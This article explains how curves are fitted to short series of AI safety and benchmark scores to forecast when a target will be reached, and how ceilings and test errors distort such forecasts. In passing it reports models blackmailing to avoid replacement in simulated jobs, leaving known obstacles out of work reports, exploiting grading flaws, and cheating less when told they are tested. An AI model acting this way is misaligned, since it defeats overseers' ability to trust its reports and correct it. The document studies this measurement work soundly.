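# Fitting curves to short series of AI safety scores to forecast when a target will be reached

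## What does it mean to forecast a success date from a safety score?

Developers and outside testers measure the safety of an AI model by running many trials and counting how often it behaves as it should. The score is usually a fraction, such as the share of attacks the model resists or the share of test conversations it completes without misconduct. Such a score is a bounded metric, meaning it can only lie between 0% and 100%. Forecasting a success date means plotting the scores of successive models against time, fitting a curve to them, and extending the curve until it reaches a value that someone has chosen as good enough.

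Such a date would be useful to anyone who plans safety research. Suppose a laboratory wants its models to resist 99% of attacks before it lets them run unattended. If the present rate of improvement will reach that target in a year, some of its safety researchers may be more useful on other problems. If it will take ten years, the laboratory needs a better method or a later launch. Some researchers already act on their beliefs about the trend. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

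An early attempt to forecast a date for success used no scores. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss AI safety and drew on a whiteboard when they expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. They then drew when they expected somebody to solve alignment. Very few had ever considered that second date, and those who drew one ended at 2037. A write-up of the meeting used this date to estimate the probability that alignment would be solved before general AI arrived. It gave the solution date a bell-shaped distribution centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared random draws from it with draws from a public forecast for an early form of general AI. Alignment came first in about 59% of the draws. A reader objected that the calculation treats the two dates as independent, and the organisers replied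 that they meant it only as an illustration. They also wanted better measures of progress, having found only a handful. Fitting a curve to safety scores is meant to base the forecast on measurements instead of guesses.

### The terms

A model that resists 90 of 100 attacks has a score, *p*, of 0.9. The shortfall is the distance from a perfect score, 1 − *p*, which here is 0.1. The odds are the ratio of successes to failures, *p*/(1 − *p*), which here is 90 to 10, or 9. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, and ln 9 is about 2.2.

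| Score | Shortfall | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 999 | 6.91 |

Raising a score from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, although the first step adds nine percentage points and the second adds less than one. The two steps also add similar amounts (2.4 and 2.3) to the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds. Forecasters often use the logit because it stretches the ends of the scale without limit. A score of exactly 100% has no finite logit, because calculating the odds would require dividing by zero.

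The ceiling, written *K*, is the highest value a series can approach, and it may be lower than 100%. If a faulty grader marks 3 of the 100 responses as failures whatever the model does, no model can score above 97%, so *K* is 0.97. The model at 90% then has a shortfall of 0.07 instead of 0.1.

A record series shows the best result so far at each point. If four successive models score 80%, 86%, 83% and 90%, the record series is 80%, 86%, 86% and 90%, which omits the third model's drop to 83%.

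The crossing date is the date on which a fitted curve reaches the target. Suppose a straight line fitted to a developer's scores is at 80% in January 2026 and rises five points a year. For a target of 95%, the crossing date is January 2029. The same line reaches 100% in January 2030 and an impossible 105% a year later, so forecasting very far ahead requires a curve that levels off.

### What real series look like

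One of the clearest examples comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January 2026, Jan Leike, who leads its Alignment Science team, argued in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looks solvable, and he based much of his argument on automated audits. Each audit starts with a written scenario, in which the model might be running a shopping assistant on the dark web or facing imminent shutdown unless people come to harm. A second AI model, the auditor, tries to get the model being tested to misbehave. A third, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best alignment measure available.

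The comparison included four Claude models released in 2025: Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on 22 May, Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Sonnet 4.5 was much better aligned than the two May models, and Opus 4.5 was better again. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5. Someone fitting a curve to the Claude models would have four data points on three dates, spread over 186 days.

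Agentic misalignment is Anthropic's name for harmful actions that models take in simulated jobs, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being replaced. Leike reports that it fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there, after fairly simple additions to the training data. That leaves nothing to forecast on those scenarios. However, Anthropic later built new simulated workplaces and again found concerning behaviour in them. The near-zero score applies only to the earlier scenarios, and scores on the new ones form a separate series.

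The public version of the audit is Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a release with 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each run every scenario once, producing 362 transcripts per model under test. Three judge models then score every transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores. Each type of behaviour gets a value between 0 and 1, and lower is better for nearly all of them. If the ceiling is 100% good behaviour, a misconduct score is therefore already the shortfall from that ceiling. It is also an average of ratings, so 0.05 could mean severe misconduct in one conversation out of twenty or a faint trace of it in all of them.

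Small choices in how refusals are counted also affect the score. An auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different branch, often because the model has refused. If the model refuses in one of three branches but complies in the last, the audit may count as a full refusal, a third of a refusal, or, if only the last branch counts, no refusal.

Anthropic warns that the absolute values are "largely arbitrary", because they depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour. If a model deceives users in 10 of 100 scenarios, adding another 100 that offer no occasion for deceit lowers its rate from 10% to 5%, even though the model hasn't changed. This doesn't invalidate comparisons between models tested on the same set, but it does undermine a crossing date, which depends on when the score reaches a particular absolute value.

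The latest results are less consistently encouraging than those of 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, improved a good deal on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

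GPT-6.2 followed in November, in two versions named Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the models, reports that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took the lack of improvement in the scores as bad news. He expects tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he sees a model that only maintains its score as falling behind.

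Newer models are better at noticing that they are in a test, which is some evidence for the first half of that argument. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task measures behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% without the line and 7% with it. The cheating rate therefore fell by 23 percentage points between versions without the line, and by 46 with it. These are quick, tentative results from one task, but they show how much two honest measurements of the same model can differ.

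Anthropic tracks this awareness in its own audits, producing a short series of scores in which higher is worse. An investigator model examines each transcript using tools that inspect the tested model's internal workings, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) lists the share of transcripts at that level for four models: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. How much this awareness distorts the misconduct scores is uncertain. Leike thought the effect was minor for the 2025 models, partly because removing one set of training data made Opus 4.5 both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more pessimistic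 after testing GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reported its conclusion that when a model is this aware of tests, a low rate of misbehaviour is not substantial evidence in either direction.

### Why the series are short

A series gains a point only when a developer releases a model. OpenAI has recently released one every few weeks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) came out on 7 October. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October, and the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November. But these are different product lines, and Astra, the top one, appears only twice. Anthropic has updated its top line at about the same pace. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November.

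More frequent releases help only if the test stays the same, and it rarely does for long. OpenAI introduced a new suite of alignment tests with GPT-6 Astra. Its September card lists a test named "Coding Deception" under the heading on deceiving users, but five weeks later the same heading lists "Blocker Deception" instead. A forecaster would have to check whether the test changed or only its name before drawing a line between the two scores.

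Anthropic's audit has changed in a similar way. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, but the scores span different versions of the test. Version 2.0 added 70 scenarios and rewrote many old ones to be more realistic. When Anthropic ran the same models with and without the realism changes, several took fewer drastic, unrequested actions with them, so part of the measured improvement came from the test. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities for misconduct, which now came later and stood out less. According to *Petri*, an online reference page about the tool, newer models had also taken over as auditor and judge by the time Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview.

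There are good reasons for all these changes. A test can't distinguish between new models once they all score zero, and a test that models recognise needs to be disguised. But the changes make it harder to build a long series of comparable scores. Running the older models again on the new test, as Anthropic did for Petri 2.0, partly solves this, but only while those models remain available.

Pooling results from different developers does not help much, because they test different things. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) sets out three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. In a joint exercise in 2025, Anthropic had to adapt its auditing agents before it could compare its models with OpenAI's. The exercise covered two Claude models and four of OpenAI's, as VentureBeat reported, and the scenarios were mostly edge cases. It compared the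 models at only one point in time, so it cannot show a trend.

### A rising line and a rising target

In March 2026, the computer scientist Boaz Barak drew the general trend from intuition, without fitting a curve to data, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*. Barak thinks alignment is improving on several measures as models become more capable, but too slowly for the higher stakes that come with greater capability. Models still give way to determined attackers, are sometimes dishonest, and exploit flaws in how their work is graded. Barak therefore wants to make the "alignment line" steeper. If the stakes keep growing, a score that was good enough for last year's models may be too low for next year's, and the date computed for reaching a fixed target will be too early. Much of the recent progress also depended on researchers being able to read and understand what today's models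 produce, and Leike worries that the trend may not continue once they cannot.

Few published forecasts fit a curve to alignment scores and name a date of success. A few safety measures have a longer history, such as the accuracy of image classifiers under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Some have no upper bound, such as the time testers need to break a model's safeguards. Much of the evidence on how such forecasts behave comes instead from capability scores, which measure what models can do. These pose the same statistical difficulty, since the share of problems a model solves cannot exceed 100% either, and the remaining gap can be just as small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

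## Which curves are used, and what does each assume about progress?

Suppose a safety score rises from 50% to 75% in two years. Depending on the curve drawn through these two readings, the score could take another eleven months to two years and eight months to reach 90%. Reaching 99% could take from sixteen months to more than nine years after the second reading, and on one curve the score never reaches 99%.

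Most of these curves have two adjustable numbers, so each can pass exactly through both readings. The forecasts differ because each curve has its own growth rule, a differential equation that sets how fast the score rises at each level. Here *p* is the score, *t* is the time in years since the first reading, *p*₀ is the score at that reading, and d*p*/d*t* is the rate at which the score is rising. The constant *r* sets the pace and is fitted separately for each curve. The notation exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

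Plant scientists have the same problem, since the share of infected plants in a field cannot exceed 100% either. R4PDE's *Population models*, a chapter of an online textbook on plant epidemics, describes four of the curves below and gives biological reasons for three of them: exponential growth, shortfall decay and the logistic. Similar reasons can apply in AI safety.

### Straight line

On a straight line, the score gains the same number of points every year, whatever its level:

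d*p*/d*t* = *r*, which gives *p* = *p*₀ + *rt*

A straight line assumes that the score rises by the same number of percentage points each year. In the example it rises 12.5 points a year, so it reaches 90% after another 1.2 years, 99% after 1.9 and 100% after 2.0, then continues above 100%.

A straight line makes sense when a constant source of change acts at a constant rate. Teaching material on APSnet, the American Phytopathological Society's website, derives a straight line this way for a disease that spreads only from the infectious material present at the start. A safety team that repairs a fixed number of known failures per year would also produce a straight line, until it ran short of failures to repair. A straight line also approximates the middle of many S-shaped curves fairly well. Between 30% and 70%, the slope of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% stays within 16% of its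 maximum.

A straight line assumes that the last few points are as easy to gain as the first. In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, usability researcher Jakob Nielsen fitted a line to the hallucination rates of 72 language models, a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as true. The rate fell by 3 percentage points a year, so the line reached zero in February 2027 and would be negative after that. Nielsen did not believe the last part of the line, because he expected the final edge cases to be harder than the rest. A second line, drawn against model size instead of date, also reached zero around 2027. This agreement is weak support, because models were growing over the same period and both lines make the same assumption about the last few points.

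### Exponential growth

Under exponential growth, the score rises by a constant percentage of its current value each year:

d*p*/d*t* = *rp*, which gives *p* = *p*₀ exp(*rt*)

Taking the logarithm of the score, ln *p*, turns this curve into a straight line. The example score grew by half in two years, or about 22% a year. At that pace, it would reach 90% after 0.9 years, 99% after 1.4 years, and 112.5% after two years.

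The case for an exponential curve is that progress leads to faster progress. In an epidemic, every newly infected plant can infect others, and in AI, better models help to build the next ones. As One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* explains, every gain on an exponential over a fixed period is bigger than the last. This can describe a bounded metric well while the score is tiny. When a model solves 1% of a test's problems, the ceiling has no noticeable effect on its next gain because almost all the problems are still unsolved.

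An exponential curve describes scores above 50% poorly. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from March 2026, criticises several charts by the business professor Ethan Mollick for this reason. One showed five scores on GDPval, a test that compares a model's work with that of human experts, with an exponential curve that doubled every 237 days. On 5 March the curve stood at 87%, already above the newest model's 83%, and it was due to pass 100% around 21 April. On another test, GPQA Diamond, the curve ran above the scores of all eight of the latest models, and the chart showed it as flat once it reached 100%.

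People who call safety progress "exponential" may mean that the failure rate keeps halving. This curve differs from exponential growth in the score and gives far more cautious forecasts.

### Shortfall decay

Shortfall decay has the remaining distance to the ceiling shrink by a constant percentage each year. With the ceiling at 100%:

d*p*/d*t* = *r*(1 − *p*), which gives 1 − *p* = (1 − *p*₀) exp(−*rt*)

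The logarithm of the shortfall, ln(1 − *p*), then falls in a straight line over time. If the ceiling is below 1, *K* replaces the 1 on both sides of the equation. R4PDE calls this curve monomolecular, and SOWISO's online course notes, *Ordinary differential equations*, call it restricted exponential growth.

In the example, the shortfall halved in two years, from 50 points to 25, so it shrinks by about 29% a year. At that rate, it would fall from 25 points to 12.5 in two years, to 10 (a score of 90%) in 2.6 years, and to 1 in 9.3 years.

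Scores should follow this curve if developers fix a constant share of the remaining failures each year. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 test prompts still make a model misbehave, and that each of those 500 has the same chance of being found and fixed within the year. If the team fixes 29% of them in the first year, that is 145 prompts, which leaves 355. With the same amount of searching, it finds and fixes 103 the next year. R4PDE gives the equivalent reason for plants, which is that infectious material increasingly lands where the disease already is.

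Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, described much the same pattern in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that getting something to work 90% of the time is the first nine, 99% is the second, and "every single nine is a constant amount of work". He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in those five years. Each nine removes nine tenths of the remaining failures, so if every nine takes the same amount of work and the work proceeds at a constant rate, the result is shortfall decay.

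Safety researchers already measure progress by how much of the gap to a perfect score has been closed. In a study of AI agents that do alignment research, Anthropic calls the gap between the starting score and a perfect one "safety headroom" and reports the fraction of it that each method closes. If each new release closed half of the gap left by its predecessor, scores that started at 50% would rise to 75% and then 87.5%.

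Exponential decay makes the strong assumption that a constant share of the remaining failures is fixed each year. If the easy failures are fixed first, that share drops and progress is slower than the curve predicts. A single intervention can also remove a whole class of failures at once. *Alignment is not solved* reports that training data (example responses, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model) took agentic misalignment to "essentially 0" in one release. A series made of a few such steps would not look like smooth decay.

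### The logit-linear fit

A logit-linear fit is a straight line through the logits:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *rt*

Here *a* is the logit at the first reading. Adding a fixed amount to the logit each year multiplies the odds by a fixed factor each year. In the example, the odds of good behaviour went from 1 to 3 in two years, so they triple every two years. After two more years they reach 9, a score of 90%. A score of 99% needs odds of 99, which takes 6.4 years from when the odds were 3.

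To recover the score, take exponentials of both sides and solve for *p*:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = exp(*a* + *rt*)

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* + *rt*)))

This is the logistic curve, the standard S-shape, with its ceiling fixed at 100%. Its growth rule is

d*p*/d*t* = *rp*(1 − *p*)

which multiplies the exponential rule by the remaining shortfall. Growth is slow at the bottom because there is little success to build on, and slow at the top because there is little left to fix. It is fastest at 50%. That is the inflection point, the moment at which an S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down.

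The best argument for this curve comes from work on capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It treats the logit of a score as α(*C* − *D*), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how closely bunched the difficulties of the benchmark's tasks are. The calculation used no dates, yet the capability of the leading models rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the logit of a score rises by about 0.55α a year, which is a logit-linear trend.

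Applying this argument to safety has two weak points. The first is that half of the argument is an assumption, since Ho and colleagues chose the logistic shape partly for its simplicity. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this choice alone sets the size of each step. On the logistic scale, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% is three, but other shapes also fit benchmark data and would divide the scale differently. The second is that a safety score would need its own equivalent of *C*, a general tendency to behave well that rises steadily from model to model, and data on capabilities can't establish that there is one.

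In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried fitting benchmark scores directly as a logistic function of release date, with a ceiling of 100%. They also tried an indirect method, which uses a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its release date and then a logistic curve to predict its score from that ability. Both methods assume the same shape of progress over time, because a logistic function of a straight line is also a logistic curve. The indirect method can use more data, because many models have a general rating but no score on the benchmark in question.

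### Same curve, different errors

A logit-linear fit and a logistic fit with a ceiling of 100% use the same curve, but software often gives different answers for them because they measure error differently. The logit-linear fit minimizes errors on the logit scale, while an ordinary logistic fit minimizes them in percentage points. The gap between 99% and 99.9% is large on the logit scale but less than one percentage point, so the logit-linear fit gives much more weight to scores near the ceiling.

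R4PDE's *Model fitting* shows how much the fitting method can matter. It uses eight weekly readings of a virus in pepper plants, rising from 0.1% to 99.9%. Fitting a line to the logits gives a growth rate of 0.278 per day, while fitting the logistic curve directly gives 0.332. Going from 50% to 99% would take 16.5 days at the lower rate and 13.8 at the higher one. The two methods agree in the invented example only because it has two points, which any two-parameter curve can fit exactly, so there are no errors for the methods to weight differently.

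### How logit-linear turns into shortfall decay

Near the ceiling, the logistic curve becomes shortfall decay. Rearranging the equation for the odds gives

1 − *p* = *p* exp(−(*a* + *rt*))

As *p* approaches 1, the *p* on the right-hand side stops mattering, which leaves

1 − *p* ≈ exp(−*a*) exp(−*rt*)

Under this approximation, the shortfall shrinks at the constant rate *r*. The approximation overstates the shortfall by about a ninth at 90% and by about a hundredth at 99%.

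In the example, the logit-linear fit reaches 99% almost three years sooner than shortfall decay. The two curves have the same shape near the top, but fitting them to the same early readings gives them different speeds. In the logit-linear fit, the shortfall shrinks at a rate of *r* times *p*, which increases as the score rises. With *r* at 0.55 per year, the rate climbs from 0.27 at 50% to 0.41 at 75% and 0.54 at 99%. Shortfall decay keeps a constant rate of 0.35, which is roughly the average over the two years of data. Near 100%, the shortfall therefore shrinks by about 42% a year in the logit-linear fit, compared with 29% under shortfall decay.

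This also limits the use of Karpathy's rule for choosing between the curves. Both are consistent with a constant amount of work per nine after the first, but going from 99% to 99.9% takes 4.2 years on one and 6.6 years on the other.

### Logistic with a free ceiling

A free-ceiling logistic has a third adjustable number, the ceiling *K*, alongside its speed and midpoint:

d*p*/d*t* = *rp*(1 − *p*/*K*), which gives *p* = *K*/(1 + ((*K* − *p*₀)/*p*₀) exp(−*rt*))

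The equation means that the score's percentage growth rate falls linearly as the score rises towards *K*. The University of Sheffield's *Introducing models of cancer dynamics* uses the same equation for tumours that run out of room. The curve becomes a straight line when plotted as ln(*p*/(*K* − *p*)) against time, but a value for *K* must be chosen first.

Two readings can't determine the curve's three parameters, so the example assumes a ceiling, *K*, of 95%. The score then reaches 90% after 2.6 years and never reaches 99%. The inflection point is at half the ceiling, or 47.5%, so growth was already slowing when the series began.

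A ceiling below 100% is plausible when there is a known cause, such as a faulty grader or, as Ho and colleagues mention, errors in the benchmark. They also point out that a score can have a floor above zero, such as the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. None of the formulas here includes such a floor.

A ceiling may also reflect the limits of the current technique. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, explored this using data from METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. This measure has no upper bound, and METR had found it growing exponentially. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve with a free ceiling to the 15 leading models and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They did not present this as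 a firm forecast and considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Growth did continue. By June 2026, One Useful Thing put the work available from a single prompt at sixteen hours or more, up from a couple of hours before the winter of 2025.

The paper's mathematical result explains how both readings of the data could look reasonable. If overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve and each arriving as the previous one levels off, the total rises roughly exponentially until the last one flattens out. Similarly, a safety score might stall at 95% under one training method until someone finds a better one. A ceiling fitted to the first method's results would be correct for that method but too low for forecasting scores after the better one arrives.

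### Gompertz, probit and complementary log-log

Three other S-shaped curves are used less often. All have a ceiling of 100% in the form given here, and they differ from the logistic mainly in how they approach that ceiling. In the table, Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that is below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of that curve at *z*.

| Curve | Growth rule, d*p*/d*t* | Formula | Straight on the scale |
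|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | *rp*(−ln *p*) | *p* = exp(−exp(−(*a* + *rt*))) | −ln(−ln *p*) |
| Probit | *r*φ(*z*), where Φ(*z*) = *p* | *p* = Φ(*a* + *rt*) | *z*, where Φ(*z*) = *p* |
| Complementary log-log | *r*(1 − *p*)(−ln(1 − *p*)) | *p* = 1 − exp(−exp(*a* + *rt*)) | ln(−ln(1 − *p*)) |

The Gompertz curve describes growth whose percentage rate shrinks by a constant percentage each year. That would suit a line of research in which each advance makes the next one harder. The curve's absolute gains per year start to shrink early, at 37% of the ceiling, and it then approaches the ceiling slowly. In the example, the growth rate falls from 30% a year at the first reading to 13% at the second. The curve reaches 90% after 2.3 years and 99% after 7.6.

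Scores follow a probit curve if the difficulty of a test's items follows a bell curve, a model passes every item below its own level, and that level rises steadily with time. The score is then the share of the bell curve below the model's level. Very hard items are rarer under a bell curve than under a logistic distribution, so the probit curve approaches 100% sooner. It reaches 90% after 1.8 years and 99% after 4.9.

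The complementary log-log curve is the Gompertz curve turned upside down and reversed in time. Its growth slows only after 63%, and it then approaches 100% quickly. One reason to believe in it is Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, if the total work done also doubles every two years, perhaps because AI agents do more and more of it. In the example, the shortfall would go from a half to a quarter in the first two years, to a sixteenth in the next two, and to a 256th in the two after that. From 75%, the score would take about 1.5 years to reach 90% and 3.5 years to reach 99%.

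No single curve fits every series best. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic, a Gompertz and a straight line to series of record scores on five capability benchmarks, with seven to ten points in each. The comparison rewarded a close fit and penalised extra parameters. The logistic scored best on the two knowledge tests, the straight line on the two mathematics tests, and the Gompertz on the coding test, where its fitted ceiling was an impossible 104%. The estimated ceiling also depends heavily on the curve. The documentation for epifitter, a software package for plant epidemics, shows three curves fitted to simulated data with a true ceiling of 80%. The estimates are 80% from the logistic, 68% from the Gompertz and 100% from shortfall decay.

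### Targets near the ceiling

The table shows how many years after the 75% reading each curve takes to reach three different targets.

| Curve | To 80% | To 90% | To 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Straight line | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Probit | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Logit-linear | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Gompertz | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
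| Logistic, ceiling 95% | 0.6 | 2.6 | never |
| Shortfall decay | 0.6 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a target of 80%, as all the dates fall within about four months of each other. For 99%, the curves that reach the target give dates spread over almost eight years. Even among the S-shaped curves with a ceiling of 100%, the wait ranges from 3.5 to 7.6 years. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls the choice between S-shapes a relatively minor issue, which seems right for comparing models in the middle of the scale but not for forecasting when a score will reach 99%.

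The curves diverge near the ceiling because their growth rates differ most there. At 75%, where the data end, the score rises by 15 points a year under exponential growth and by 9 under shortfall decay. At 95%, it rises by 19 points a year under exponential growth and by less than 2 under shortfall decay.

The same effect can make a forecast look robust. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, fitted a logistic curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which scores can exceed 1. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, whereas Pimpale and colleagues had used 1.67 for the same benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic found that moving their ceiling by 0.25 shifted the forecast by only about half a year. But their target was 1.5, three quarters of the way to the assumed ceiling. If the target had been 1.9, lowering the ceiling by 0.25 would have put it out of reach.

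## Where is the ceiling, and can it be estimated?

Errors in a test keep its ceiling below 100%. The official answer to a question may be wrong, or the grader may check for something that isn't in the instructions. A forecaster who fits a curve without allowing for such errors can predict a date for a score that no model should be able to reach.

Some of the most careful counts of such errors concern SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI published in August 2024. It has 500 problems from real bug reports in twelve open-source Python projects. A model sees the report and the code and writes a fix, which must pass automatic tests that the model hasn't seen. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimated that 5–10% of the problems are invalid, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 95%. Of the 85 problems that none of five leading systems had solved,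 they checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. If the same proportion holds for all 85, about 6% of the test is invalid. Applying it also to problems that only one or two of the systems had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

Eight months later, a larger audit implied a lower ceiling. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these problems (59.4%). That is 16% of the whole test, so the ceiling would be about 84%. One problem's tests require a specific function name that the problem description never gives, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

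Models have since scored above 84%. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, put the leading models at 80–95% in September 2026. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a detail that was not in the task but came from the software's release notes. The audit had counted the problems that a model should fail if it has only the information in the task, and some models had additional information.

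The same thing happened with SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken, which implies a ceiling near 70%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%. This is partly because some broken problems are too easy, with tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers marked 34.1% of all problems as broken, including 9.4% of all problems where this was the main fault. If those are counted as solvable, the implied ceiling is about 75%, which is still below the best score.

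Inconsistent graders also lower the ceiling. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged whether they would accept fixes to their own projects. They accepted only 68% of the human-written reference fixes, even though the projects had already adopted all of them. METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

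Finally, a model may occasionally fail an item it can normally do easily, perhaps because a tool crashes. Such failures are rare, but they can distort a curve with a ceiling of 100%. METR bases its task-length estimates on a curve of this kind, a logistic curve of success rate against task length that approaches 100% for the shortest tasks. If the curve gives a trivial task a 99.99% chance of success, a single failure has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make that failure more probable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that, for recent models, reasonable alternative fits lower the task length at 50% success by up to 35% and raise the length at 80% success by up to 100%.

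### Floors and rescaling

Guessing creates a floor, such as 25% on a test with four options per question, so an early rise from 25% to 30% is the start of the curve. A test of resistance to harmful requests can also have a floor, because a model too weak to carry out a request may count as having resisted it.

If both limits are known, a simple rescaling deals with them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses one for WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code:

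rescaled score = (raw score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate)

Raw scores below the guessing rate become zero. If the guessing rate is 25% and the maximum is 97%, a raw score of 61% becomes 50%, and a raw score of 90% becomes (90 − 25)/(97 − 25), or 90.3%. Any of the curves can then be fitted to the rescaled scores with a ceiling of 100%.

Rescaling also magnifies errors. Dividing by 0.72, as here, turns a one-point error in the raw score into a 1.4-point error. An error in the maximum matters most near the top. If the true maximum is 92% instead of 97%, the raw 90% rescales to 97%, and the remaining shortfall drops from about 10 points to 3. A raw score above the assumed maximum rescales to above 100% and has no logit. Epoch AI took its guessing rates and maximums from the benchmark. Most safety tests come with no such figures, so the forecaster has to find a ceiling some other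 way.

### The 90% plateau in image classification

The most thorough attempt to find the ceiling of a safety score concerns CIFAR-10, a set of pictures that each show one of ten things, such as a horse or a truck. An attacker tries to make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing each pixel by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The score is the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right. By early 2024, the best classifiers got nearly 100% of ordinary pictures right but only 71% of attacked ones.

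Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger models and more data would close the gap. They trained classifiers of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures of seven quality levels. In all, they did 238 training runs. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss (a measure of its errors) from its size and training data. For pictures of perfect quality, the equation is

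*L* = 6.69/*N*^0.24 + 9.89/*D*^0.23 + 0.48

where *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training pictures. Making the model ten times larger cuts the first term by 42%, and ten times more pictures cut the second by 41%. Nothing reduces the 0.48. With 316 million parameters and 100 million perfect pictures, the three terms are 0.06, 0.14 and 0.48, so about 70% of the loss would remain however far developers scaled up.

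To convert loss into accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their own models' results: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*. The predicted plateau is 89.8% accuracy, which corresponds to a loss of 0.48. They also used the scaling law to choose a better balance of model size and data, which produced a record accuracy of 73.71%. Reaching human level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of the time.

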